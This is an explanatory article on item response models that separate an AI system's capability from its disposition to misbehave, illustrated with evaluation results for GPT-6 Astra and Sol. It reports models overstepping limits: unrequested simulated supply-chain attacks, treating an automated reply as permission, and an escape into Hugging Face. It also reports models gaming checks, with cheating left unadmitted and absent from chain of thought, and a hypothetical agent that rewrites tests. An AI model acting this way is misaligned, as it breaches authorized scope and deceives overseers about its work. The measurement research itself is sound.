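# Item response models in which AI misbehavior requires both capability and disposition

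## Capability, disposition and item response models

An item response model is a formula for the probability that a test-taker gives a certain response to a question, given some hidden trait of the test-taker and some properties of the question. Psychologists developed these models to score exams and questionnaires. AI safety researchers have begun to use them on tests where the test-taker is an AI system, each question is a scenario that offers a chance to misbehave, and the response of interest is misbehavior. A system misbehaves only if it is both able and inclined to.

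A comparison from September 2026 illustrates how hard it can be to tell ability from inclination. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through cybersecurity evaluations before its public release and looked for unrequested attacks on targets outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so no action touched a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to measure what the model attempts without them. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

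Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's. Astra could be more willing to attack, or better at it. The rates count only completed attacks, so they don't distinguish runs in which a model tried and failed from runs in which it never tried.

Astra is almost certainly the more capable of the two. In December AISI published results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the network in every completed run and Sol in none. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, also puts Astra ahead of Sol on three suites of offensive-security tasks, with success on the easy challenges of one suite up from 14% to 63%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the AISI network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured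 router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Sol probably had the same head start, in which case these flaws inflate Astra's absolute score more than its lead.

Much of the evidence on inclination points the other way. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company then built a test of whether a model stays within bounds when its task is very hard or impossible. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that without production safeguards, Sol went out of bounds in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity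 misaligned behavior as Sol.

These are a developer's tests of its own product, and the system card states that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what they can show. But AISI gives much the same reason, awareness of the simulation, as the main limitation of its own result. Astra may therefore be the less inclined of the two models to attack and still complete more attacks because it is much better at them. Or AISI's scenarios may have brought out an inclination that OpenAI's did not.

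### What capability and disposition mean

Capability here means a system's latent skill at noticing opportunities for a given kind of misbehavior and carrying it out. Disposition means its latent tendency to take such an opportunity once it has noticed it and is able to act on it. Many AI papers call this tendency "propensity". Both traits are latent because researchers can't observe them directly and have to infer them from behavior. Since noticing is part of capability, a system's failure to notice an opportunity gives no evidence about whether it would have taken it.

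OpenAI has reported on capability and disposition separately at least once, in the system card for GPT-5.6. It wrote that Sol could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, which describes capability. It also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more readily than GPT-5.5, though still at low absolute rates. This is closer to describing disposition, although a newer model may also be better at finding ways to overstep.

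Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a general account of what kind of thing these traits are. Their model case is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. They treat an AI system's traits in the same way, as stable links between conditions and behavior. Such a trait has some causal basis in the system and comes in degrees. It also allows comparison between two systems that have never faced identical conditions. (They call all traits of this kind "dispositions", capability included, and reserve "propensity" for what is here called disposition.)

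A capability shows in how the probability of a behavior changes with task demands, and a propensity in how it changes with incentives. Task demands are features of a situation that make an act harder, such as the number of steps in a calculation or the specialist knowledge that a cyberattack requires. Incentives alter the reasons for an act without changing its difficulty. Examples include a prompt that presents the act as justified and signs that someone is monitoring. Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity to measure in both cases as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behavior v given the features π of the context and the latent properties θ of the system. An evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how p changes.

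AISI did a little of this with Astra when it rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain listed, local parts of the environment. The attack was presumably no harder than before, so comparing the two conditions mainly tests disposition. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It also often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the runs where it asked, at least, Astra had clearly noticed the opportunity to attack. Sol never asked, which is as consistent with missing the opportunity as with seeing it and not pursuing it.

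The traits also have to belong to a specific system. As Voudouris and colleagues point out, a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, but the glass and the box together are a different object with different properties. Astra with its classifiers off is like the glass without the box, so the 29.2% describes the model and does not estimate how often the public product would attack anything.

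### The one-trait logistic model

A misbehavior rate depends on the choice of scenarios as much as on the system. Voudouris and colleagues compare reporting such averages to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts or a hand flinches. If five of the eight react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different score for the same tea.

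Item response models deal with this by giving every item its own parameters. An item here is one test scenario, and it scores 1 if the system misbehaves and 0 if it does not. In the one-trait logistic model the probability of a 1 is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and θ is the system's trait. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which the probability is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is at that point, where its slope is a/4.

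Suppose a system has θ = 1 and an item has b = 0 and a = 1.5. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5, and P = 1 / (1 + 0.223) = 0.82. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the same system would have a probability of 0.62, which is closer to the 0.50 of a system at θ = 0. A response to that item would therefore be weaker evidence of which of the two systems produced it. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every item, leaving only θ and b.

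Item response models estimate difficulty from the responses, so it can differ from the label a test's designer assigns. For example, Sol's success rate was 14% on the challenges Irregular labeled easy and 15% on those it labeled medium.

To fit the model, researchers record responses as zeros and ones in a grid with a row for each system and a column for each item. They then find the values of θ, a and b that make the observed grid most probable, assuming that once θ is known, one response gives no further information about another. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Researchers commonly set the average system's θ to zero. A θ of 1 then locates a system relative to the others in the study, which is part of why Voudouris and colleagues doubt that models fitted to responses alone measure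 capabilities or propensities at all.

### Why one trait is too few

When the response is misbehavior, θ in this model becomes a general tendency to misbehave, which rises if a system grows either more skilled or more willing. Combining the two would be acceptable if systems ranked in the same order on every item. The model requires this, because when every a is positive, the system with the higher θ has the higher probability of misbehavior on every item.

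Astra and Sol do not fit that pattern. Astra has the higher rate in AISI's scenarios (29.2% against 6.3%), while Sol has the higher rate in OpenAI's scope test (48% against 0%). No single θ for each model can produce both orders. The two organisations ran their tests under different conditions, and either result may be flawed, so the reversal casts doubt on the one-trait model but does not formally refute it.

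The reversal can occur if misbehavior requires both capability and disposition. Completing a long attack takes a great deal of skill, while stepping outside the permitted bounds on a hopeless task may take much less. A model could be skilled enough for the small violation and quite willing to commit it, yet still fail at the long attack. That would explain Sol's results. Astra's are harder to explain, because it overstepped in none of OpenAI's cases but in more than a quarter of AISI's runs, and lack of skill is an unlikely reason for the zero. If both results are sound, AISI's scenarios must have given Astra more reason to misbehave or less reason to hold back.

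So items need two difficulties as well. Write θ_C and θ_D for a system's capability and disposition, and b_C and b_D for an item's difficulty on each side. The capability component C is the probability that the system can misbehave on the item, and the disposition component D is the probability that it does so given that it can. Each may have a logistic curve of its own:

C = σ(a_C(θ_C − b_C)) and D = σ(a_D(θ_D − b_D)).

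A high b_C means that the misbehavior is hard to spot or carry out, and a high b_D means that the scenario offers little temptation or a strong deterrent. These two item parameters represent the distinction that Voudouris and colleagues draw between task demands and incentives.

### A coding agent that could alter its tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, to fix a bug. The fix counts as working if it passes the automated tests, and the agent has permission to edit every file in the project, including those tests. The agent could repair the program or rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

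To cheat in this way, the agent needs the capability to notice that it can edit the test files, work out which change would produce a pass, and make that change without crashing the test run. It also needs the disposition to do this rather than keep working on the bug or report that it is stuck.

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they often left it out of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. An evaluator who finds no mention of the test files in an agent's reasoning therefore cannot conclude that the agent never noticed them.

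Four hypothetical agents each attempt this task many times. The rate at which each one alters the tests is its C times its D.

| Invented system | C | D | Rate of altering the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and inclined | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3% |
| Strong and disinclined | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Strong and inclined | 0.95 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Weak and disinclined | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

If both of the item's difficulties are 0 and both of its discriminations are 1, a C of 0.95 corresponds to θ_C = 2.94 and a C of 0.05 to θ_C = −2.94. A D of 0.6 corresponds to θ_D = 0.41 and a D of 0.1 to θ_D = −2.20.

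An evaluator who sees only the last column will rank the weak, inclined agent as safer than the strong, disinclined one, because its rate is 3% rather than 9.5%. Yet the weak agent misbehaves in 60% of the cases where it is able to, compared with 10% for the strong agent. The ranking by raw rates is right for these exact agents on this exact task, where the weak agent will corrupt fewer test suites, but it can reverse if capability changes. Raising the weak agent's C to 0.95 without changing its D would increase its rate from 3% to 57%, while raising the strong agent's C to 1 would increase its rate only from 9.5% to 10%.

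Capability can change without anyone training a new model. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all have improved the results of its December network test. If a model has a low rate of misbehavior only because it lacks capability, that rate may rise after such changes.

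By the same arithmetic, AISI's two percentages do not establish whether Astra or Sol has the higher disposition to attack. If both models have a C of 0.97 on the attack scenarios, the reported rates imply a D of 0.30 for Astra and 0.065 for Sol. But if Astra's values stay the same and Sol's C is 0.105, the same rates imply a D of 0.60 for Sol, twice Astra's. Equal capability is hard to believe, because Astra always succeeded in the network test and Sol never did. But that test does not measure C in the scenarios where AISI counted the attacks, and without that value, either model could have the higher disposition.

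## Models that multiply the two components

The rates for the four invented coding agents came from multiplying C by D. With both logistic curves written out, that multiplication is the noncompensatory model:

P = σ(a_C(θ_C − b_C)) × σ(a_D(θ_D − b_D)).

The usual alternative is the compensatory model, which adds up the weighted traits and applies the logistic function only once:

P = σ(a_C θ_C + a_D θ_D − b).

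An item has two difficulties in the noncompensatory model and only one, b, in the compensatory model. Both models come from educational testing, where the traits are skills and a 1 means a correct answer. Tamano and Mochihashi (2026), in *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, use the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x to show why a model might multiply the two components. To solve it, a student must be able to both work with fractions and solve equations. Excelling at one does not help a student who cannot do the other.

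### The shape of each model

In the noncompensatory model, the probability of misbehavior is near zero when either capability or disposition is low, and it is high only when both are high. In the compensatory model, the probability depends on a weighted sum of the two, so a strong enough disposition can make misbehavior almost certain even when capability is very low.

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) compares the curves along which P is one half. In the compensatory model, the curve is a straight line from upper left to lower right. In the noncompensatory model, it comes down from the top close to θ_C = b_C, bends, and continues to the right close to θ_D = b_D.

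The bend lies at trait values above both difficulties. When a system's traits match the difficulties, C and D are each 0.5 and P is only 0.25. If the two components are equal, each must be √0.5, or about 0.71, for P to reach 0.5. By Tamano and colleagues' formula, each trait is then at b + σ⁻¹(√0.5)/a, where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function. With a discrimination of 1, that is 0.88 above the difficulty. Unequal components, such as 0.95 and 0.53, can also give a P of about 0.5. But P is never higher than the smaller component, so if C is below 0.5, P is too, however high D is.

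The noncompensatory model multiplies the probabilities C and D, while the compensatory model multiplies their odds. (This is exact if b equals a_C b_C + a_D b_D.) The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A system with a C of 0.05 and a D of 0.95 has odds of 1 to 19 on capability and 19 to 1 on disposition. The product of these odds is 1, so the compensatory P is 0.5, while the noncompensatory P is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

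The table applies both formulas to the same traits, with every discrimination at 1 and every difficulty at 0.

| θ_C | θ_D | C | D | Noncompensatory P | Compensatory P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −2.94 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| −2.94 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| −2.94 | 5.88 | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.997 |

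When C is 0.05, increasing disposition raises the noncompensatory P from 2.5% toward a ceiling of 5%, while the compensatory P rises from 5% to 95%. Changing b would not remove this contrast, because in the compensatory model a large enough disposition outweighs any lack of capability. For example, setting b to 1.10 makes the two models agree at 25% when both traits are 0, but the compensatory P is still 86% for the weak system with a θ_D of 5.88.

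The two models also differ in how quickly P changes with θ_D. In the noncompensatory model, the rate is a_D × C × D(1 − D), so for the same D it is 19 times as high at a C of 0.95 as at a C of 0.05. This is why the behavior of weak systems provides so little information about their disposition. In the compensatory model, the rate is a_D × P(1 − P), in which C has no separate role.

### Origins in ability testing

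Sympson proposed multiplying logistic curves in 1978, with a separate difficulty and discrimination for each skill. Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, introduced the multicomponent latent trait model (MLTM) in 1980. Tamano and Mochihashi explain that Sympson's model leaves the discriminations free, while Whitely's fixes them all at one. In their simulations, which let skills change over time, the fixed version was good enough to infer the skills in most cases.

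Whitely's larger contribution was to observe the components directly. *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* (Embretson and Yang, 2006) describes how she did this with verbal analogies, such as "dog is to puppy as cat is to what?" People first answered ordinary multiple-choice items. Later, they saw the same analogies without the answer options and had to state the rule. In another subtask, they received the correct rule and had to pick the option that fitted it. Each analogy produced three scores, one for the whole item and one for each component.

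With three scores, a researcher can check how the components relate to the whole. Let h be the probability of passing the whole item after passing both subtasks, and g the probability of passing it after failing at least one. The probability of passing the whole item is then

h × C × D + g × (1 − C × D),

which reduces to C × D when h is 1 and g is 0. A value of h well below 1 might mean that the item needs something the subtasks leave out. A value of g well above 0 might mean that people can get the answer by another route.

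But h and g can also take such values when the product model is right. Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 people answering 15 items, with C × D as the true probability of success on each item. They got an h of 0.64 and a g of 0.29 because they drew the response to the whole item separately from the responses to the subtasks. Passing both subtasks indicated high traits but did not guarantee that both components would work again on the next attempt. An evaluator who tests an AI agent's skill in one run and watches for misbehavior in another should expect the same effect.

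The subtasks don't have to use the same items as the main test. Embretson and Yang describe a study of synonym questions with two components, thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it was right. The study measured the components on different items and fitted all the responses together. Success depended far more on thinking of a synonym than on judging it.

In 1984 Embretson added an explanation of the difficulties. Her general component latent trait model predicts each component's difficulty from features of the item that a researcher can score in advance:

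b_C = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …,

where each q is a feature and each w is a weight that the researcher estimates. The other component has its own features and weights. In reading tests, for example, vocabulary and sentence structure affect how hard it is to take in a paragraph, while the amount of inference a question requires affects how hard it is to choose an answer.

For a misbehavior scenario, b_C could be modeled from task demands, such as the number of steps in the act, and b_D from incentives, such as signs of monitoring. An evaluator could then predict how a system would behave in a scenario that nobody has run.

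The accuracy of such predictions depends on the features. When Embretson and Yang simulated this model, their features correlated at 0.75 with the true difficulties of one component and at 0.65 with those of the other. The estimated variances of the two traits were 0.69 and 0.55, although the true variances were both 1. The difficulties predicted from the features varied less than the true difficulties, which lowered the estimated trait variances too. An evaluator who scored only some of what makes scenarios hard or tempting would probably underestimate how much AI systems differ.

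In 1995, Embretson used the same model to separate components without any subtasks, on a test of abstract reasoning. She hypothesized that success required working memory and general control of one's own thinking. Earlier studies had shown that the number and level of the rules in a problem predicted its difficulty well, and she attributed that difficulty to working memory. She treated the demand on general control as the same for every problem. The credibility of the separation depends on these assumptions.

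All of these models assume that every item requires every component, which is rarely true of a broad test. In *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, Embretson and Yang (2013) let the set of components vary from item to item, and they applied their model to a large-scale mathematics test. The model also divides each component into more specific attributes, so a teacher could learn both the broad area in which a student is weak and the particular skills behind that weakness.

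A Q-matrix is a table of zeros and ones that records which components each item needs. If an item needs only one component, the product includes only that component's curve. In tests of misbehavior, an item would need only disposition if the instructions pointed out the forbidden option and the act took a single trivial command. An item would need only capability if the evaluator ordered the system to carry out the act and the system reliably obeyed such orders.

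### Partially compensatory and partially noncompensatory

The word "noncompensatory" is slightly too strong for the product model, because a higher value of one component can partly make up for a lower value of the other. With C at 0.6, raising D from 0.6 to 0.9 raises P from 0.36 to 0.54. A system with a C of 0.9 and a D of 0.6 also has a P of 0.54. This compensation stops only when one component is close to zero.

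This may be why authors disagree about the name. Chalmers (2020), in *Partially and Fully Noncompensatory Response Models for Dichotomous and Polytomous Items*, calls Sympson's product "partially noncompensatory". *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* calls it "partially compensatory" and uses the same term for an additive model with an interaction term:

P = σ(a_C θ_C + a_D θ_D + a_CD θ_C θ_D − b).

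If a_CD is positive, disposition matters more in capable systems than in weak ones, as it does in the product model. The two models diverge for systems that are very low on both traits, because multiplying two negative trait values gives a positive number. Suppose a_C and a_D are 1, a_CD is 0.5 and b is 0. A system at −4 on both traits then has a P of σ(−8 + 8), or 0.5. The product model gives it about 0.0003. The interaction model can therefore approximate the product model over a moderate range of traits, but it would be a poor choice for systems outside that range.

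*Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* simulated data from the interaction model and from the product model, then fitted both models and the plain compensatory model to each data set. The model that had generated the data predicted response probabilities most accurately, but the usual measures of fit sometimes favored the compensatory model. Errors in the item parameter estimates were reasonable for the interaction model but quite large for some items in the product model. Because a comparison of fit may not identify the right model, a researcher who prefers the product model for AI misbehavior needs a reason to think that the misbehavior requires both traits.

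"Partially compensatory" has yet another meaning in *Multidimensional Noncompensatory, Compensatory and Partially Compensatory Item Response Model*, a help page for sirt, a package for the statistical language R. There it refers to a formula that slides between the two standard models. Write x for a_C θ_C − b_C and y for a_D θ_D − b_D, where each b is now on the scale of the whole expression. The formula simplifies to

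P = e^(x+y) / (1 + e^(x+y) + μ(e^x + e^y)).

The terms in the denominator are weights for four possible states of a system facing an item. The 1 stands for having neither component, e^x for having only capability, e^y for having only disposition, and e^(x+y) for having both. When μ is 1, all four states count and the formula is the product model. When μ is 0, the states with only one component drop out, leaving the compensatory model. The compensatory model is therefore a strange account of misbehavior, because it gives the probability that a system has both components, given that it has either both or neither.

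A researcher can estimate μ instead of choosing it. Mary Ann Simpson's dissertation, *Use of a Variable Compensation Item Response Model*, took a similar approach to puzzles in which people complete a pattern. She used a related model with an adjustable degree of compensation and data on 14,875 members of a British cohort study. She found some evidence that the degree of compensation depended on how much working memory a puzzle required. In her simulations, the model recovered its parameters adequately when she constrained each item's difficulty to be the same on both dimensions. That constraint would be hard to accept for misbehavior, because a scenario can be easy to exploit and still offer little temptation.

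Chalmers instead introduced models that he calls "fully noncompensatory", a name implying that they allow no trade-offs. He compared them with Sympson's product model in simulations, including versions for items with more than two ordered response levels. When he fitted each type of model to data generated from that type, the two fitted about equally well. The fully noncompensatory models' estimates were less biased and varied less from sample to sample. These advantages in estimation don't show that real responses, from people or from AI systems, follow the stricter form.

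### Models with yes-or-no traits

In the models described so far, capability and disposition are continuous. Cognitive diagnostic models, which psychologists use to find out which skills a student has mastered, usually treat each trait as present or absent. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* describes the DINA ("deterministic input, noisy and gate") model as one of the simplest of these, if not the simplest.

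The "and gate" is a product of zeros and ones. Let α_C be 1 if a system has the capability that an item requires and 0 otherwise, and define α_D the same way for disposition. Then α_C × α_D is 1 only if the system has both. The "noise" consists of two probabilities. A student who has every necessary skill slips and answers wrongly with probability s, and a student who lacks at least one guesses correctly with probability g. For misbehavior, a slip would be a run in which a system with both the capability and the disposition does not misbehave. A guess would be an accidental harmful act or a scoring error.

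With an s of 0.1 and a g of 0.02, a system with both traits misbehaves in 90% of runs. A system that lacks capability, disposition or both misbehaves in 2%, so items that need both traits cannot be used to distinguish these three cases. The continuous product predicts different rates for them, such as the 3%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the invented coding agents. But DINA may be a reasonable simplification for an act that depends on a single piece of knowledge, such as a password, which a system either has or lacks.

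### Models with ordered steps

A system can't decide whether to take an opportunity it has not seen. Embretson and Yang give a similar argument for multiplying probabilities in ability tests. People solve complex items in stages, and a later stage needs correct information from the earlier ones. Each factor after the first is therefore a conditional probability, the chance of passing a stage given success at the stage before. D is defined as this kind of conditional probability.

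Psychologists build the order into item response trees, or IRTree models. The trunk of the tree is the question of whether the system can misbehave on the item. A "no" ends the branch. A "yes" leads to the question of whether it does. The tree has three possible endings, with probabilities 1 − C, C(1 − D) and C × D. For the invented coding agents they are:

| Invented system | Cannot alter the tests | Can, but does not | Alters the tests |
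|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and inclined | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Strong and disinclined | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Strong and inclined | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak and disinclined | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

If an evaluator could observe all three endings, separating the traits would be easy. The weak, inclined agent is able to alter the tests in 5% of runs and does so in 3%, so its D is 3/5, or 0.6. If the evaluator records only whether the tests were altered, the first two columns merge into a single score of 0, and the tree becomes the ordinary product model. The two models describe the same process, but the tree requires data that distinguish all three endings.

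Each question in the tree has its own difficulty. *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models’ ability to recover item parameters* notes that personality researchers use "difficulty" somewhat loosely to mean the trait level at which a person has an even chance of endorsing a statement. b_D is a difficulty in this sense, so a high b_D means that only a strongly inclined system is likely to misbehave in the scenario, not that the scenario is hard for the system in the ordinary sense.

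A tree can also have more than two steps. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* extends the "and" rule of DINA to items with several ordered levels, where reaching a level requires every skill needed for that level and the levels below it. A three-step tree would describe many kinds of misbehavior more accurately than a two-step one, because the system has to notice the opportunity, choose to take it, and then succeed, and both the first and last steps depend on capability.

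Suppose that in half of its runs the weak, inclined agent notices that it can edit the tests, and that its edits work one time in ten. Its C is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, as before. If its willingness to try does not depend on whether the edit would work, it tries in 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of runs and succeeds in 3%. An evaluator who counted attempts would therefore report ten times as much misbehavior as one who counted successes. AISI's rates for Astra and Sol are based on successes.

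### Scoring safe behavior as 1

An evaluator might prefer to give a system 1 for behaving safely and 0 for misbehaving. In the compensatory model this choice is harmless. Because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), the probability of safe behavior is

σ(b − a_C θ_C − a_D θ_D),

which is the same model with every sign reversed. It fits the data exactly as well as before.

The noncompensatory model changes form. The probability of safe behavior is

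1 − C × D = (1 − C) + C(1 − D).

A system is safe if it is unable to misbehave, or if it is able but unwilling. An "and" model of misbehavior is therefore also an "or" model of safety.

Multiplying after the reversal is a mistake. Software for the noncompensatory model treats a score of 1 as requiring every component, so if an evaluator supplied it with safety scores, the fitted model would describe a system that is safe only when it is both unable and unwilling to misbehave. The weak, inclined agent is unable to misbehave in 95% of runs and has a 40% chance of being unwilling. Multiplying those figures gives it a 38% chance of behaving safely, but it is safe in 97% of runs. For the strong, disinclined agent, the result is 4.5% instead of the correct 90.5%. In practice, the software would adjust its estimates to match the observed rates, so the error would appear as distorted estimates of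 traits and difficulties, which are harder to spot than a wrong percentage.

Diagnostic models have an "or" version called DINO, the "deterministic input, noisy or gate". Its rule is 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), which equals 1 if at least one trait is present. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method* presents this rule alongside the one for DINA. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories* gives the example of insomnia, which either anxiety or depression can cause. A DINA model of misbehavior with the traits "able" and "willing" is identical to a DINO model of safety with the traits "unable" and "unwilling", if the slip and guess probabilities are also swapped.

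Researchers often call "or" models like DINO compensatory, which makes them easy to confuse with the additive logistic model. But the additive model represents neither the "or" rule nor the "and" rule. When each of two components has a probability of one half, the "and" rule gives 0.25 and the "or" rule gives 0.75. The additive model must give 0.5, because reversing the scores leaves its form unchanged.

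### Why the product has fixed axes

In a compensatory model with two traits and no further restrictions, the traits affect the response probabilities only through the sum a_C θ_C + a_D θ_D, and many different pairs of traits and discriminations give the same sum. The product model avoids this problem.

If a system has traits of 2 and −1 and an item has discriminations of 1.2 and 0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.5, or 1.9. Rotating both axes of the map by 45 degrees changes the traits to 0.71 and −2.12 and the discriminations to 1.20 and −0.49, but the sum is still 1.9. Rotation by any angle leaves the sum unchanged for every system and item. If the model assumes, as is common, that the two traits are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal variance, the rotated traits satisfy that assumption too.

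After the turn, one axis measures roughly how high a system is on both traits together, and the other measures how far its disposition exceeds its capability. The original and turned axes predict every response equally well, so we cannot tell from the responses which direction on the map is capability. Embretson and Yang compare this kind of model to factor analysis, the standard technique for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated measurements, and point out that another rotation might reflect the intended trait better than the one a researcher reports.

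They also warn that the dimensions reflect correlations between items, which depend on who took the test. If people who are good at one process tend to be good at another because of shared schooling, the two may look like a single dimension. The same could happen with AI systems if the developers of the most capable models also trained them hardest against misbehavior. Capability and disposition would then have a strong negative correlation, and an exploratory analysis might find one dimension instead of two.

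In the product model, each factor contains only one trait. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, C and D would each depend on both new traits, and the formula would no longer have the form the model requires. On the map, the line where P is one half has two arms that run parallel to the original axes. Rotating the axes does not move the arms, so a researcher who saw enough of the surface could tell that the axes had been rotated. In the compensatory model the lines are straight, so they have no bend from which a researcher could work out the original directions of the axes.

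This works only if the bend is visible. If every system in a study were so inclined to misbehave that D was close to 1, P would almost equal C, and the responses would follow a single curve determined by capability. Locating both axes therefore requires systems and items that cover both arms.

A researcher can also fix the axes of a compensatory model by using a Q-matrix to set some discriminations to zero. Items that need only capability then define one axis, and items that need only disposition define the other. But the researcher has to know in advance which items belong to each group.

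Multiplying the two components gives the same result in either order, so swapping their traits and item parameters leaves every prediction unchanged. A researcher may therefore be able to tell from the responses that there are two separate requirements, but not which one is capability. Labeling them takes outside information, such as a subtask that tests skill alone or an item feature, like the number of steps in an attack, that should affect only one of the difficulties. As Embretson and Yang acknowledge, the theory behind the labels could be wrong, in which case the components might have little to do with how the test-takers perform.

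## Why disposition cannot be estimated for low-capability models

Even with the product model's axes fixed, an evaluator may be unable to place some systems on both. Ordinary misbehavior scenarios give almost no evidence about the disposition of a system with low capability, because when C is close to zero, C × D is close to zero whatever the value of D.

### What one response is worth

Suppose an evaluator knows an agent's C on the task with the editable tests and wants to find out whether its D is 0.6 or 0.1. The agent will alter the tests with probability 0.6C if D is 0.6 and 0.1C if D is 0.1. C cancels in the ratio, so a single instance of altering the tests favors 0.6 by 6 to 1, whether the agent is weak or strong.

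Unlike an unsafe run, a safe run provides much less evidence about disposition (D) when capability (C) is low. With a C of 0.95, a safe run has a probability of 0.43 if D is 0.6 and 0.905 if D is 0.1, so it favors the lower value by about 2 to 1. With a C of 0.05, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.995, so a safe run barely changes the evaluator's estimate of D, and nearly all of a weak agent's runs are safe.

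Fisher information puts this into one number, which measures how much an average response narrows the estimate of a trait. To find it, take the logarithm of the probability of each possible response and work out how fast it changes as θ_D rises. (Tamano and Mochihashi use the same slopes to update their estimates of students' skills.) With a for a_D, the slope is a(1 − D) for a misbehavior and −a(1 − D) × CD/(1 − CD) for a safe run. Then square both slopes and average them, weighting each by how often that response occurs:

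CD × a²(1 − D)² + (1 − CD) × a²(1 − D)² × (CD)²/(1 − CD)².

This simplifies to

I = a² × C × D(1 − D)² / (1 − C × D).

When C is 1, the formula reduces to a²D(1 − D), the information in the one-trait logistic model. As C approaches zero, the denominator approaches 1 and the information falls to zero in proportion to C.

Information from independent responses adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires total information of 4. If a is 1 and D is 0.6, each response contributes 0.212 when C is 0.95, so the evaluator needs about 19 responses. When C is 0.05, each response contributes 0.00495, so the evaluator needs about 808. Even then the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for D that runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

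The table gives the number of responses for the same standard error at other values, again with a discrimination of 1.

| C | D = 0.1 | D = 0.6 | D = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47 | 19 | 173 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 58 | 1,768 |
| 0.2 | 242 | 183 | 6,821 |
| 0.05 | 983 | 808 | about 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 4,933 | 4,142 | about 167,000 |

The systems in the last column are the worrying ones because they would misbehave at nearly every opportunity they could use. Their rate of misbehavior is already close to its ceiling of C, so a further rise in D barely changes it.

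Measuring weak systems takes so many runs for two reasons. In 808 runs, an agent with a C of 0.05 is able to misbehave about 40 times, and the other 768 runs provide no information about its disposition. The evaluator also can't tell which 40 runs those were. If the record identified them, about 333 runs would be enough.

Using more discriminating scenarios helps only a little. Information grows with the square of the discrimination, so an item would need a discrimination about 6.5 times as high to offset the drop in C from 0.95 to 0.05. Choosing items with a lower b_C works better, because it raises C itself. An adaptive test could do this automatically, since it picks each item based on the answers so far. *Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing Using Non-Compensatory Item Response Theory Models* (Hsu and Wang, 2018) adapts three selection methods to noncompensatory models, including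 one that picks items by their Fisher information.

All these counts assume independent responses. If an evaluator runs one scenario 808 times, any peculiarity of that scenario affects every run, and the result may reflect the scenario more than the system's θ_D.

### No misbehavior in 100 runs

Evaluators of weak systems often have no misbehavior to analyze at all. If the true rate is P, the probability of 100 safe runs in a row is (1 − P)^100, which falls to 5% when P is about 0.03. An evaluator who sees 100 safe runs can therefore put an approximate 95% upper bound of 3% on the rate. (The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs.)

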